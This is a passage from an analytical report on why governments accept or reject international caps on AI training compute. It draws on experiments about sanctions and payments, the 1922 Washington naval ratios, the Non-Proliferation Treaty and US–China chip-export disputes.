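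The White House accord resembles such a programme quite closely. Zuckerberg had the idea after discussing regulation with the Speaker of the House, who has great influence over which bills reach a vote. The terms are modest, and Zuckerberg recruited nearly all the leading American labs. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, which is how the experiments suggest an official would respond.

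The comparison has limits. Participants in the experiments judged environmental programmes, and most people can picture pollution more easily than a misaligned model. The accord also followed a summer of AI break-ins, which may have reduced public trust in the companies involved. The accord mentions future laws, and Zuckerberg called it "a start", so it was not openly presented as a replacement for legislation.

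Amodei has made the accord less useful for reassuring legislators. A voluntary programme reassures them most when the whole industry calls it sufficient, but Amodei, one of the six signatories, has since told them that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Anthropic's own voluntary steps could still reassure legislators, though Amodei doesn't intend this. A senator who reads that Anthropic has delayed a model and let evaluators in may conclude that the industry is managing the problem, although Meta and xAI have made no such promises about their next models.

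## When threats and payments increase resistance

AI treaty drafters rely mostly on penalties, such as sanctions and the loss of AI chips, to bring in reluctant governments. Payments are a gentler alternative. But pressure or money sometimes makes people resist a demand more. This contradicts the simplest form of bargaining theory, in which both should work because a penalty makes refusing less attractive and a payment makes signing more attractive.

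How much this matters depends on the size of the reaction. In the two-country example, the leader was 3 units short of accepting a strict ceiling, partly because it counted losing control of the decision as a loss of 13. Suppose the other country offers it a payment of 4, or threatens sanctions that would cause it a loss of 5. Either may offend the leader, which would add to the 13.

| Inducement | Added offence | Value of signing | Value of refusing | Result |
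|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3 | 0 | Refuses, 3 short |
| Payment of 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Signs |
| Payment of 4 | 6 | −5 | 0 | Refuses, 5 short |
| Sanctions costing 5 | 0 | −3 | −5 | Signs |
| Sanctions costing 5 | 3 | −6 | −5 | Refuses, 1 short |
| Sanctions costing 5 | 6 | −9 | −5 | Refuses, 4 short |

An inducement backfires only if the offence it causes is larger than the inducement. Sanctions that cause an offence of 3 fail, but they don't backfire, because they still leave the leader closer to signing than before.

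An outside observer sees a refusal whether a threat merely failed or also made the target more stubborn, so for many failed threats in history it is unclear which happened. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, warned that an adversary can simply ignore a public red line, though they did not recommend giving up red lines. They were writing as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border. Russia invaded three weeks later despite American warnings, but this doesn't show that the warnings made Moscow more determined.

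### Honour, freedom and sacred values

Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, use the word "provocation" for an increase in a target's resolve caused by a threat or the use of force. They argue that targets resist because backing down would show other rivals that threats work, and because it can feel dishonourable whether or not anyone else is watching. In the 1790s, French agents demanded bribes from American diplomats. The demand did no physical harm, but it caused fury in the United States and a surge of support for a stronger military. On this account, threats provoke the most resistance when they are public, explicit and insulting. A private warning should provoke less, and an apology with compensation usually eases tensions.

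In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that one feels is being taken away. According to the handbook chapter *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* (2026), the theory assumes that people believe they have certain freedoms and often try to restore one that is threatened, even though they may not always want the freedom itself. Commands should therefore cause more resistance than suggestions, and a payment should cause little as long as the recipient feels free to refuse it. The theory could explain why the Pentagon fought Anthropic over two uses of Claude that the Pentagon said it did not want, but so could a wish to keep its options open.

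If someone holds a value sacred and won't sell it at any price, offering money for it can cause outrage, and so can threatening a fine. The issue then becomes effectively indivisible in a negotiation. Polite wording would not make a cash offer acceptable, but a symbolic concession, such as an apology for past disrespect, might help.

These accounts lead to different advice. A diplomat who privately and courteously offers a government $40 billion to close a research programme avoids provocation and probably reactance, but may still insult something that the government or its supporters hold sacred.

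### Money for Iran's nuclear programme

*Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) tested such an offer on 75 Iranians. Eight of them said Iran should not give up its nuclear programme no matter how great the benefits, which the researchers treated as the mark of a sacred value. Half the participants then judged a deal in which Iran would give up the programme and the United States would drastically reduce its military aid to Israel. The others judged the same deal with $40 billion from the European Union added. Among the eight, those who saw the offer of money expected the Iranian people to be angrier about the deal. Eight people are too few to settle anything, but the result was striking enough to justify a larger test.

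By the middle of 2010 the team had run two much larger experiments, this time in Farsi. The one on nuclear energy had 1,418 participants, 56% of them living in Iran. In every version of the deal, Iran and Israel would give up nuclear energy and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. Some participants saw only those terms, others also saw an offer of $40 billion for Iran, and the rest were also told that the UN would impose more sanctions if Iran refused.

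In this experiment, 193 people (14%) regarded the programme as a sacred value. Adding the money or the threat lowered their approval of the deal (p = 0.04) and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians (p = 0.01). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no effect, so a lower value is stronger evidence. Everyone else responded similarly to all versions of the deal. The researchers also asked whether the deal seemed designed to mislead Iranians, and found that suspicion did not explain the result.

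The fall in approval is less certain than the rise in anger. Its p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which allows only for a fall. A test that also allowed for a rise would give about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers also merged the money and sanctions groups after finding no significant difference between them, so the experiment doesn't establish that either money alone or sanctions alone would backfire.

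In the other experiment, 579 Iranians considered the same deals for nuclear weapons. Almost the same share, 13%, held weapons as a sacred value, but adding money or sanctions had no significant effect on their approval or expected anger.

Participants' other answers suggest a reason. They felt more strongly about Iran producing its own nuclear energy than its own nuclear weapons, and more strongly that it needed the energy to be treated with respect. They also gave energy more national value and were more inclined to call it a religious duty. So the backfire appeared where people tied the programme more closely to sovereignty and respect. If only military security mattered to them, we would expect the reverse, because a bomb deters attack better than a power station does. If AI works the same way, a government may be more offended by money to close a civilian research programme that it has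 celebrated as proof of national independence than by money to give up an AI weapon.

The evidence for that contrast is weak. Only 75 people in the weapons experiment held a sacred value, so it could easily have missed an effect of the same size. When the researchers compared the experiments directly, they found weak evidence that the backfire effect on anger differed between them (p = 0.07) and no real evidence that the effect on approval did (p = 0.55).

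A belief held by one person in seven may still matter greatly. The Iranians who held it were more religious than the others and felt closer to the regime, and a small group can block a deal if the government needs its cooperation. But the experiments asked ordinary people about imaginary deals. A minister who has to pay for imports might find $40 billion harder to refuse.

The researchers thought real events confirmed their findings, because Iran had enriched more uranium as sanctions tightened. This is weak evidence, because governments tighten sanctions when a programme is growing, so enrichment and sanctions would rise together even if sanctions had no effect on Iranian resolve. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pressure only increases resistance. But the 2015 deal let Iran keep enriching uranium on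 its own soil, whereas every deal in the experiments required it to give up the whole programme. Pressure may have worked partly because the final terms let Iran's leaders say they had kept what they called an inalienable right.

### How an attack changes public resolve

In February 2016 Dafoe and colleagues gave 1,761 Americans a story about a dispute over whether the US military could operate in the East China Sea. Some read only the background, while others also read that China had shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. Reading about the attack raised the share willing to use force to back up American claims from 40% to 64%. It also raised the share willing to accept at least a low risk of war from 42% to 58%, and the share willing to accept some further military deaths from 27% to 38%. A public that cared only about the losses from a war should have become more cautious, because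 the attack made those losses look larger.

Something other than honour or reputation could explain this. The attack might have taught respondents that China was more aggressive than they had thought, which would make a tougher policy sensible. To test this, the researchers wrote another pair of stories, in which a Chinese plane makes dangerous passes close to an American one. In one, the planes narrowly miss each other, and in the other they collide and the American pilot dies. China behaves almost the same way in both, and respondents drew similar conclusions about its intentions. Even so, 58% supported using force after the collision, compared with 46% after the near miss. Respondents were also more willing to bear economic costs after the collision, but the increases in their tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war were small enough to be due to chance.

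Respondents seem to have become more determined because a rival had caused the death, rather than because any loss makes people want to carry on so that it will not have been for nothing. The researchers tested this with a pilot who dies when his plane crashes in a storm on a routine patrol. Respondents who read about that death were no more determined than those who had read only the background.

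After the attack or collision, respondents put much more weight on punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. The evidence that they worried more about America's reputation was only suggestive. Respondents seem to have been driven more by anger and honour than by calculations about future rivals, although the researchers doubt anyone can yet separate the two kinds of motive.

A pilot's death is a much stronger provocation than a treaty clause about sanctions. For AI, the experiment is therefore most relevant to physical enforcement. If one country sabotaged another's data centre and killed a technician, the public in the second country might well become more determined to build advanced AI, even if it had been lukewarm before. The experiment is a much weaker guide to how people would respond to losing access to chips.

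Leaders may also react differently from the public. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. President Kennedy resisted his commanders' pressure to strike back and offered a deal, which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted. Kennedy knew that retaliation could lead to nuclear war. A leader who thought AI might be as dangerous would have a similar reason to hold back, but one who thought the danger was small would have less reason to resist an angry public.

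### Commands and suggestions

Most experiments on reactance are persuasion studies that compare messages telling people what they "must" do with milder ones. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between forceful language and reactance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Forceful language had a correlation of 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with negative thoughts about the message. Angrier people tended to be less persuaded, with a correlation of −0.23.

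These effects are small, and multiplying them (0.21 × −0.23) gives only about −0.05, a rough estimate of how much forceful wording weakens a message by making people angry. Stressing the gains from complying rather than the losses from refusing made no significant difference to reactance. A diplomat should therefore worry more about seeming to give orders than about whether to present a cap as a way to avoid disaster or to secure the benefits of AI. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives* likewise advises campaigners that tone matters far more than framing.

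Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The results broadly fit reactance theory but varied considerably between studies. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that reactance was consistently but rather weakly linked to rejecting the advice. Messages with more commanding features did not reliably provoke stronger reactions, so a negotiator can't count on reducing resistance just by removing words like "must" from a draft.

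A message can also annoy people without pushing them toward the opposite view. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) examined messages about the scientific consensus on climate change. The messages may have irritated conservatives, but the pooled evidence did not show that they backfired.

Governments spend more time on a proposal than a smoker spends on a leaflet. Officials review it with lawyers and generals, so irritating wording is unlikely to be their main reason for refusing. The United States did not sign even the Call for Control, whose text was very mild, though its title was less so. Wording probably matters more in speeches, which voters hear directly and which can make it embarrassing for a leader to concede later.

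Drafters can soften a cap only so far, because a binding rule has to say what states must do. They can still let governments choose their methods, for example by fixing a ceiling on training compute and letting each country decide how to enforce it. If a government accepts the same obligations once its rival stops lecturing it, it was objecting to how the demand was made. A government defending a prerogative would still object, because it would still lose the power to decide for itself.

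### Why a threat needs a promise

A threat can also fail because the target expects to suffer even if it complies. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will keep them safe. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that scholars have paid too much attention to whether threats are believable and too little to whether the promise to spare a target that complies is believable. A state's power makes its threats more believable, but it also makes it easier for the state to make another demand later.

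The researchers tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, who played policy advisers in an imagined crisis in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. It threatens to put pressure on American forces in the region if Washington refuses. The researchers varied which country was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had gone back to demand more.

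When China had kept the earlier deal, respondents were about 13% less willing to resist its new demand. They found its promise of restraint more believable and its threat no less believable, which suggests that a state can show restraint without looking weak. On a five-point scale, Chinese military superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more believable and the promise about 0.2 points less believable. Overall, respondents were less willing to resist a stronger China.

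Pressure worked in this experiment, but nobody died in the scenario, and China asked for islands that did not belong to the respondents' country. Americans might have answered differently if asked to give up American territory. As in the Iranian studies, the respondents were also not real decision-makers. The researchers found similar results when they repeated their analysis on people whose backgrounds more closely resembled those of policymakers, which slightly reduces this concern.

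Libya shows that assurances can help but can also lose their value. Before giving up his nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar al-Gadhafi repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government. Another leader could reasonably conclude that the United States might break such a promise after a country gives up its weapons.

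A country earns a reputation for restraint by not asking for more once its rival has complied, which is difficult with AI caps. Better algorithms let developers train more capable models within a fixed compute limit, so countries that want a cap to stay effective will have to keep asking for lower ones. A government that accepts 10²⁵ FLOP today can expect a request for 10²⁴ later, even from an honest partner.

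Negotiators could reduce the problem by agreeing at the start on a formula for lowering the ceiling, perhaps tied to measured progress in algorithms. Later reductions would then be part of the original deal, and a demand outside the formula would clearly be a breach. This might make the first deal harder to reach, since the parties would have to settle years of reductions at once. The formula would also do little to reassure a government that distrusts its rival on other matters. The chip restrictions that the United States imposed just before the Shenzhen summit probably made it harder to persuade Beijing that American demands would stop at an agreed point.

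### The chip-sale remarks of 2025

In July 2025 the US government said it would let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with export limits. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that China would not get America's best chips, or even its third best, and that the aim was to sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the following month that some senior Chinese leaders had found the remarks insulting, and that regulators had then moved to discourage Chinese companies from buying the H20.

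This appears to be provocation, even though the offer was to sell China something it wanted. The remarks were public, explicit and disrespectful, and they touched on China's status as well as its independence. Turning down useful chips also hurt Chinese AI companies. If the report is right, American officials made their policy less effective by describing it in a way that would please their audience at home.

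But a Chinese official could have reached the same decision without feeling offended. Lutnick's remarks were insulting, but they also confirmed that Washington wanted to keep China dependent on American chips. A government that had hoped to use the H20 for a few years while building its own industry would have reason to reconsider. Dafoe and colleagues used their collision story to separate the effect of new information from that of wounded honour. Nobody can separate the two in the H20 case, because the insult and the information came in the same sentence.

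Beijing had other reasons to discourage H20 purchases. It wanted Chinese companies to buy from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei instead. Members of the US Congress had also proposed that exported AI chips include a way to verify their location, and at the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but Beijing could have worried about foreign hardware in its data centres even if it had not been insulted. Discouraging purchases may also have been a bargaining move, meant to suggest that China needed American chips less than Washington believed.

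The timing does little to show which explanation is right. Lutnick spoke within about a day of the news that sales would resume, so a reaction to his remarks would look much like a reaction to the sales. Accounts of what senior leaders felt are also hard to check, and Chinese officials might have found it useful for Washington to think its rudeness had caused the problem.

Lutnick's insult may have hastened China's decision to discourage purchases of American chips, but a plan to build a domestic chip industry explains much better why the reluctance lasted 16 months. If the insult had been the main reason, the reluctance should have faded with time and as the United States offered something better. By Treasury Secretary Bessent's account, Chinese companies were still ordering few American chips in November 2026, even though they could by then get licences for the much more powerful H200.

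## Equal limits, unequal limits and limits set by a rival

A government that would accept a limit on its own AI may still reject an agreement because of what it allows a rival to do. Suppose the leading country's largest training run uses 10²⁷ FLOP, the follower's uses a quarter of that, and both would double every year without a limit. The table gives the size of each country's largest run two years later, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

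| Limit | Leader | Follower | Follower's share of the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Freeze at current levels | 10 | 2.5 | 25% |
| Equal ceiling at the leader's current level | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Equal ceiling at the follower's current level | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| Ratio of 5:3, with the leader held at its current level | 10 | 6 | 60% |

A freeze preserves the leader's advantage. An equal ceiling set at the leader's current level lets the follower catch up while the leader stands still, and one set at the follower's level forces the leader to cut its largest training run by three quarters. The 5:3 ratio gives the follower more than twice the compute it would have under a freeze, but the follower has to sign an agreement that never lets it catch up.

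An equal cap on research compute can widen the gap in deployed AI. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each may use 0.5 for research, China has 0.5 left for running AI in its economy and army, while the United States has 8.5. The American advantage in deployed AI grows from 9:1 to 17:1.

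Political scientists say that a government cares about relative gains when it judges a deal partly by what its rival gets. In 1988, Joseph Grieco proposed a formula in which a deal is worth V − k(W − V), where V is the government's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much the government minds the difference. If a freeze brings the follower 8 and the leader 14, the follower values it at 2 when k is 1 and at −4 when k is 2. When k is 2, the follower refuses a deal that would have made it safer. Fear that the leader will turn its extra gain into power over the follower is enough to cause this refusal, even without wounded pride.

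### The naval ratios of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty ranked the great powers by setting unequal limits on their fleets. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at great expense. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap many of those they had and fix the ratio between their fleets, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. According to Kansas State University, this "stop now" plan set limits at about half of what the US Navy's General Board wanted, and the board protested without success.

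The final treaty set a ratio of 5:5:3, allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. France and Italy got 175,000 each. Hughes said the ratio reflected existing strength, but he counted ships still under construction, of which the Americans had many. Japan's delegates objected that counting only finished ships would give Japan a larger share. Negotiators who tried to freeze AI at "current levels" would have the same dispute over whether to count half-built data centres.

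Japan demanded a fleet with 70% of the American tonnage, and the United States insisted on 60%, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes. The difference mattered to Japanese planners because they believed a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70%, just under that margin, but 1.67 times at 60%, well over it.

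Governments can seldom tell a rival's sincere refusal from a bargaining position, but Hughes's government could read the Japanese delegation's instructions. The Black Chamber, an American codebreaking bureau, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages between delegations and their governments, according to the US Army. In a cable in late November, Tokyo authorised its delegation to retreat to 65% and, if it had no alternative, to 60% in return for a freeze on military bases in the Pacific. Hughes held out for 60% and got it. He had settled most of his plan before the conference and changed little of it afterwards, so the cables probably gave him the confidence to wait but did not change his strategy.

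Japan did get its freeze on bases. The United States agreed not to strengthen its fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain accepted the same limit for Hong Kong, as Japan did for Taiwan and several island groups. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. Without a strong base west of Hawaii, an American fleet would have reached Japanese waters far from repairs and fuel, which partly made up for Japan's missing tonnage. One American critic, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), thought Japan had won. He called the argument over 60% or 70% "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real strategic aim.

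Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, had sound reasons to accept a lower limit than the United States. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that Japanese moderates feared the cost of an arms race and that Katō saw an advantage in making the Americans shrink their fleet. The navy was already taking roughly a third of Japan's budget. In an open race the United States could have built far beyond 5:3, so the ratio restrained it more than it restrained Japan.

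Pride also played a part, but the negotiators were able to accommodate it. Hughes had put the new battleship *Mutsu* on his list for scrapping, although Japanese schoolchildren had given money towards it. Japan insisted on keeping the ship, and the conference let the Americans and British have extra ships so that the ratio stayed the same. France resented being level with Italy, and it had a strategic reason to object. It had to defend an Atlantic coast as well as a Mediterranean one, so equal fleets would have left it weaker than Italy in the Mediterranean.

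### Why Japan left

At the London conference of 1930, which extended the limits to smaller warships, Japan again asked for a higher ratio. The question took nearly two months to settle, according to Aberystwyth University. Japan got almost 70% overall in the new categories but a lower share of heavy cruisers. Many of its admirals were furious, and that November a nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed the treaty through.

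In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It proposed a "common upper limit" instead, the same maximum for every great power, and walked out of further talks in January 1936 when the others refused. The limits lapsed at the end of that year.

In *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers*, Ward (2017) attributes the break to status, arguing that a rising power turns against the international order when its people come to believe that the established powers will never treat it as an equal, whatever it does. Japan had failed to get a clause on racial equality into the League of Nations covenant in 1919. The United States barred Japanese immigrants in 1924, and in 1933 the League condemned Japan's seizure of Manchuria. Japanese hardliners could then present the 5:5:3 ratio as one more insult, and moderates who defended it seemed to be accepting the insult.

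There are also good strategic explanations. Japan's expansion in China made a war with the United States more likely. For years the Americans had built fewer ships than the treaty allowed, so Japan's fleet was more than 60% the size of theirs. But in 1934 Congress authorised construction up to the limit. Japanese designers had also begun work on battleships much larger than the treaty permitted, hoping that quality would make up for numbers.

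Strategy explains Japan's acceptance of the limits in 1922 rather well. It explains the withdrawal less well, because ending the limits freed a rival with far larger shipyards to build, as Katō had understood, and Japan could not afford to build up to an equal ceiling. A government that cared only about the naval balance might have asked again for 70%, the figure its planners had calculated, which was easier for the other powers to grant than parity in principle. Ward's account, which emphasizes status, explains the demand for parity better. But status cannot be the whole explanation, since the ratio Japan accepted in 1922 was also unequal. Officers who wanted a larger budget also had good reason to talk about honour, so their speeches don't show what motivated them.

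### Why most states accepted an unequal nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is more unequal than the naval ratios, and about 190 states have joined it. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept international inspections, which the treaty does not require of the five.

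The states without weapons got three things in return. Their neighbours made the same promise, which for many was the largest benefit. The treaty affirmed their right to civilian nuclear technology and committed members that had it to share it. The five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though with no deadline. Most members gave up very little, because they had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb.

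West Germany's acceptance of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to explain, because the country could have built nuclear weapons. The conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss compared the treaty to Versailles, the humiliating peace imposed on Germany in 1919. West Germany still signed in 1969, while American nuclear weapons protected it.

India made a similar complaint and refused to sign the treaty. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later, early enough for the treaty to recognise it as a nuclear power. India would have had to go without nuclear weapons permanently beside a nuclear-armed rival. Indian diplomats asked the nuclear powers for security guarantees and for real obligations to disarm. They got a promise of talks and a Security Council resolution that they thought inadequate. India tested a device in 1974, and its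 officials later called the system "nuclear apartheid".

The contrast with West Germany suggests that states that resent second-class status can tolerate it much more easily when someone else provides their security. But India also valued its independence from both Cold War blocs and did not want to become anyone's client, so it might have seen even a firm security guarantee as infringing its prerogatives. In 2008 India accepted international inspection of its civilian reactors in exchange for nuclear trade, and kept its weapons. It was evidently willing to admit some inspectors, provided it did not have to accept permanent inferiority to China.

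An AI treaty that let existing frontier projects continue but barred new ones would put some country in India's position, and which country would depend on the cutoff date. Countries further behind might accept if they got something like the civilian half of the nuclear bargain. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, considers an American offer of assured access to frontier AI in return for safety commitments. It lists serious obstacles. Many governments do not trust American assurances, those with little to offer in return have no way to enforce them, and large-scale AI disasters seem remote to countries with more immediate economic worries. The last problem is probably the worst, because the nuclear treaty's main benefit was relief from a danger that its members already feared.

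### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted nearly every country into three tiers of access to American AI chips. According to *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025), 18 close allies could buy more or less freely, while about 25 adversaries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most countries fell in between and were each capped at roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, though a government could raise its cap by making a security agreement with Washington.

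The rule split the European Union, placing ten members in the top tier and seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one. The European Commission said the same day that it was concerned, and that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member that spends heavily on American weapons, was in the same tier as countries that belonged to no alliance, and it protested too. China, already in the bottom tier, called the rule an abuse of export controls.

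The cap would have had little or no effect on many of the middle-tier countries before 2027, because they had no plans to buy anything close to 50,000 chips. Immediate losses therefore do not easily explain their objection. They may have objected to being ranked below other countries, or worried that the cap might constrain them in 2028 and that only Washington could raise it.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and said that it "would have stifled American innovation". The Commerce Department added that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. So the administration itself treated unequal status as a reason to drop the rule. But Nvidia and other American companies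 had fought the rule because they wanted the sales, and they might well have won even if no other country had complained.

The repeal did not restore confidence. Frazier distinguishes weak AI sovereignty, where a country shares control of its chips, data and models with trusted allies, from strong sovereignty, where everything is domestic. He argues that the rule pushed governments towards strong sovereignty by making the United States look like an unreliable supplier. Washington gave them another reason to seek it in June 2026, when it blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. According to the Stanford memo, the main worry abroad was that the United States had a "kill switch", rather than that the model was dangerous. This suggests that other countries may see a safety measure as a threat when one country can impose it on everyone else.

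### Pacing joined to export controls

Amodei's plan to slow frontier AI has the same difficulty with China. In the September essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, stop smuggling and crack down on unauthorised distillation (training a model on a rival model's outputs). Amodei also wrote that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible" (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). In the November essay, Amodei calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

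Amodei links the two because a lead gives labs time to be cautious. If American labs are seven months ahead, they can spend at most seven months on safety work before a rival that keeps going catches up. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei accepts this limit on how far democracies can slow down by themselves. Export controls would loosen the limit. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the November essay, the argument is that a protected lead gives companies room to develop their models more carefully. Amodei also thinks that authoritarian governments would use powerful AI badly, so on this view preserving the lead is itself a safety measure.

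Chinese commentators see American proposals to limit AI as a plan to make the American lead permanent. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes Amodei's prediction that the curbs would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator, told the paper that it was contradictory to want China's cooperation on pacing while restricting its access to chips to slow it down. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that *China Daily* compared the labs' proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who said that AI governance should not become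 a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages".

These are state newspapers, and the experts they quote rarely depart from the government's line, which dismissed the call for pacing as fearmongering. The argument is still sound as arithmetic. Suppose the two countries in the table have an equal ceiling at the leader's level. If the leader also denies the follower the chips it needs to reach that ceiling, the follower may stay near 2.5 while the leader stays at 10. The equal ceiling would then freeze the gap between them. An Anthropic policy paper looking ahead to 2028 used Xin's phrase approvingly, saying that action against smuggling and distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

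Anthropic's paper also claimed that a lead of this size would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. It might, if China lost hope of catching up and wanted the best deal available, as Katō did. But it could also hinder those efforts, since a country that is far behind loses most from a freeze. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, and want the United States to be ready to use threats to bring it into a mutual one. An opinion article in The Brussels Times adds that China is building power stations much faster than the United States, so a ceiling now would constrain China just as its own advantages began to matter.

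Dodge and Hochberg, writing for an American defence institute, make the opposite complaint. They say that China wants AI arms control because it is behind, and that it would ignore the limits while American courts made American companies obey. Each side has good reason to refuse the agreement it fears, but they fear different agreements. The Chinese critics picture a cap combined with a chip embargo, which would lock in America's lead. Dodge and Hochberg picture an equal cap that only America obeys, which would let China win the race.

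Neither complaint depends much on prerogatives. China objects mostly to its position behind the United States, and a change in the terms could test that objection. The naval negotiators won acceptance of an inferior ratio by making a concession on bases, which the ratio did not cover. An American government could similarly offer to ease chip controls in steps as China complied with an equal ceiling. The danger is that chips sold under the deal would remain in China if the deal collapsed. China also might not value the offer much, since its companies have been ordering few of the American chips they can already get. But if Beijing turned down an equal ceiling that it had the chips to reach, the charge that pacing only protects the American lead would be much weaker.

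### What people count as fair

Relative gains cannot explain why a follower would reject the 5:3 ratio in the table, but research on fairness can help. The ratio gives the follower more compute than a freeze would, both in absolute terms and relative to the leader. A government that cared only about power would accept it, but the ultimatum game suggests that many people would not. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Players often reject very small shares, even though rejecting costs them money.

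*Fair Is Fair* (Kertzer and Rathbun 2015) combined a laboratory bargaining experiment with archival research on British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars. "Prosocial" negotiators, who care about the other side's outcome, exploited a strong bargaining position less than "proself" negotiators, who care mainly about their own. But when prosocial negotiators faced a consistently selfish partner, they bargained just as selfishly. A leader that uses every advantage may therefore lose the cooperation of the negotiators on the other side who were most willing to deal. How far this applies to Beijing or Washington is uncertain, since governments choose their negotiators and can overrule them.

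Equal terms may also help an agreement last. *Distributive Justice and the Durability of Peace Agreements* (Druckman and Albin, 2011) coded sixteen peace agreements from the early 1990s for the principles of equality, proportionality, compensation and need. Agreements centred on these principles held up better in difficult conflicts, and equality accounted for most of the effect. With only sixteen cases, this evidence is suggestive at best, and warring parties who could agree on equal terms may already have been readier for peace.

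Fair limits on AI are hard to agree on because each country can find a principle that suits it. If each cuts its largest run by half, the leader goes from 10 to 5 and the follower from 2.5 to 1.25. The leader can say that it gave up four times as much, and the follower that it is still at a quarter of the leader's level. China could also ask for equal compute per person, which would entitle it to about four times the American total. A government that wants a better deal can always argue that it is fairer, so negotiators can't use fairness to settle on a single number.

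Who proposes a limit also affects whether people think it is fair. In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep nuclear cuts by both superpowers, changing only who was said to have proposed it. The share who thought the plan was even-handed or favoured the United States was 90% when it was attributed to President Reagan, 80% when it was attributed to unnamed analysts, and 44% when it was attributed to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Some of the drop is sensible, since a rival is unlikely to propose a plan that hurts it, but many people distrusted terms from Gorbachev that they would have welcomed from Reagan.

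This makes *China Daily*'s complaint about the guest list one of the easier ones to meet. The United States could invite Chinese officials and scientists to help draft a ceiling from the start without giving China any more chips or giving up its own right to reject the result. Chinese officials who favour a limit would then have a text that they could defend at home as partly their own, which the Japanese moderates of the 1930s never had.

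## Binding force, duration and the right to leave

A government that helps write a ceiling on training compute may still refuse to commit to it permanently. Drafters can loosen the commitment without changing the ceiling by making the promise non-binding, leaving enforcement to each country, setting an expiry date or letting members leave. Each of these lets a government keep more of its prerogatives when it signs, but gives the other members less reason to rely on its signature.

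### Hard and soft law

In 2000 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explained why states so often choose soft law. They defined hard law as binding and precise obligations that a third party, such as a court or an agency, has authority to interpret and apply. Law is soft when at least one of these traits is weak or missing.

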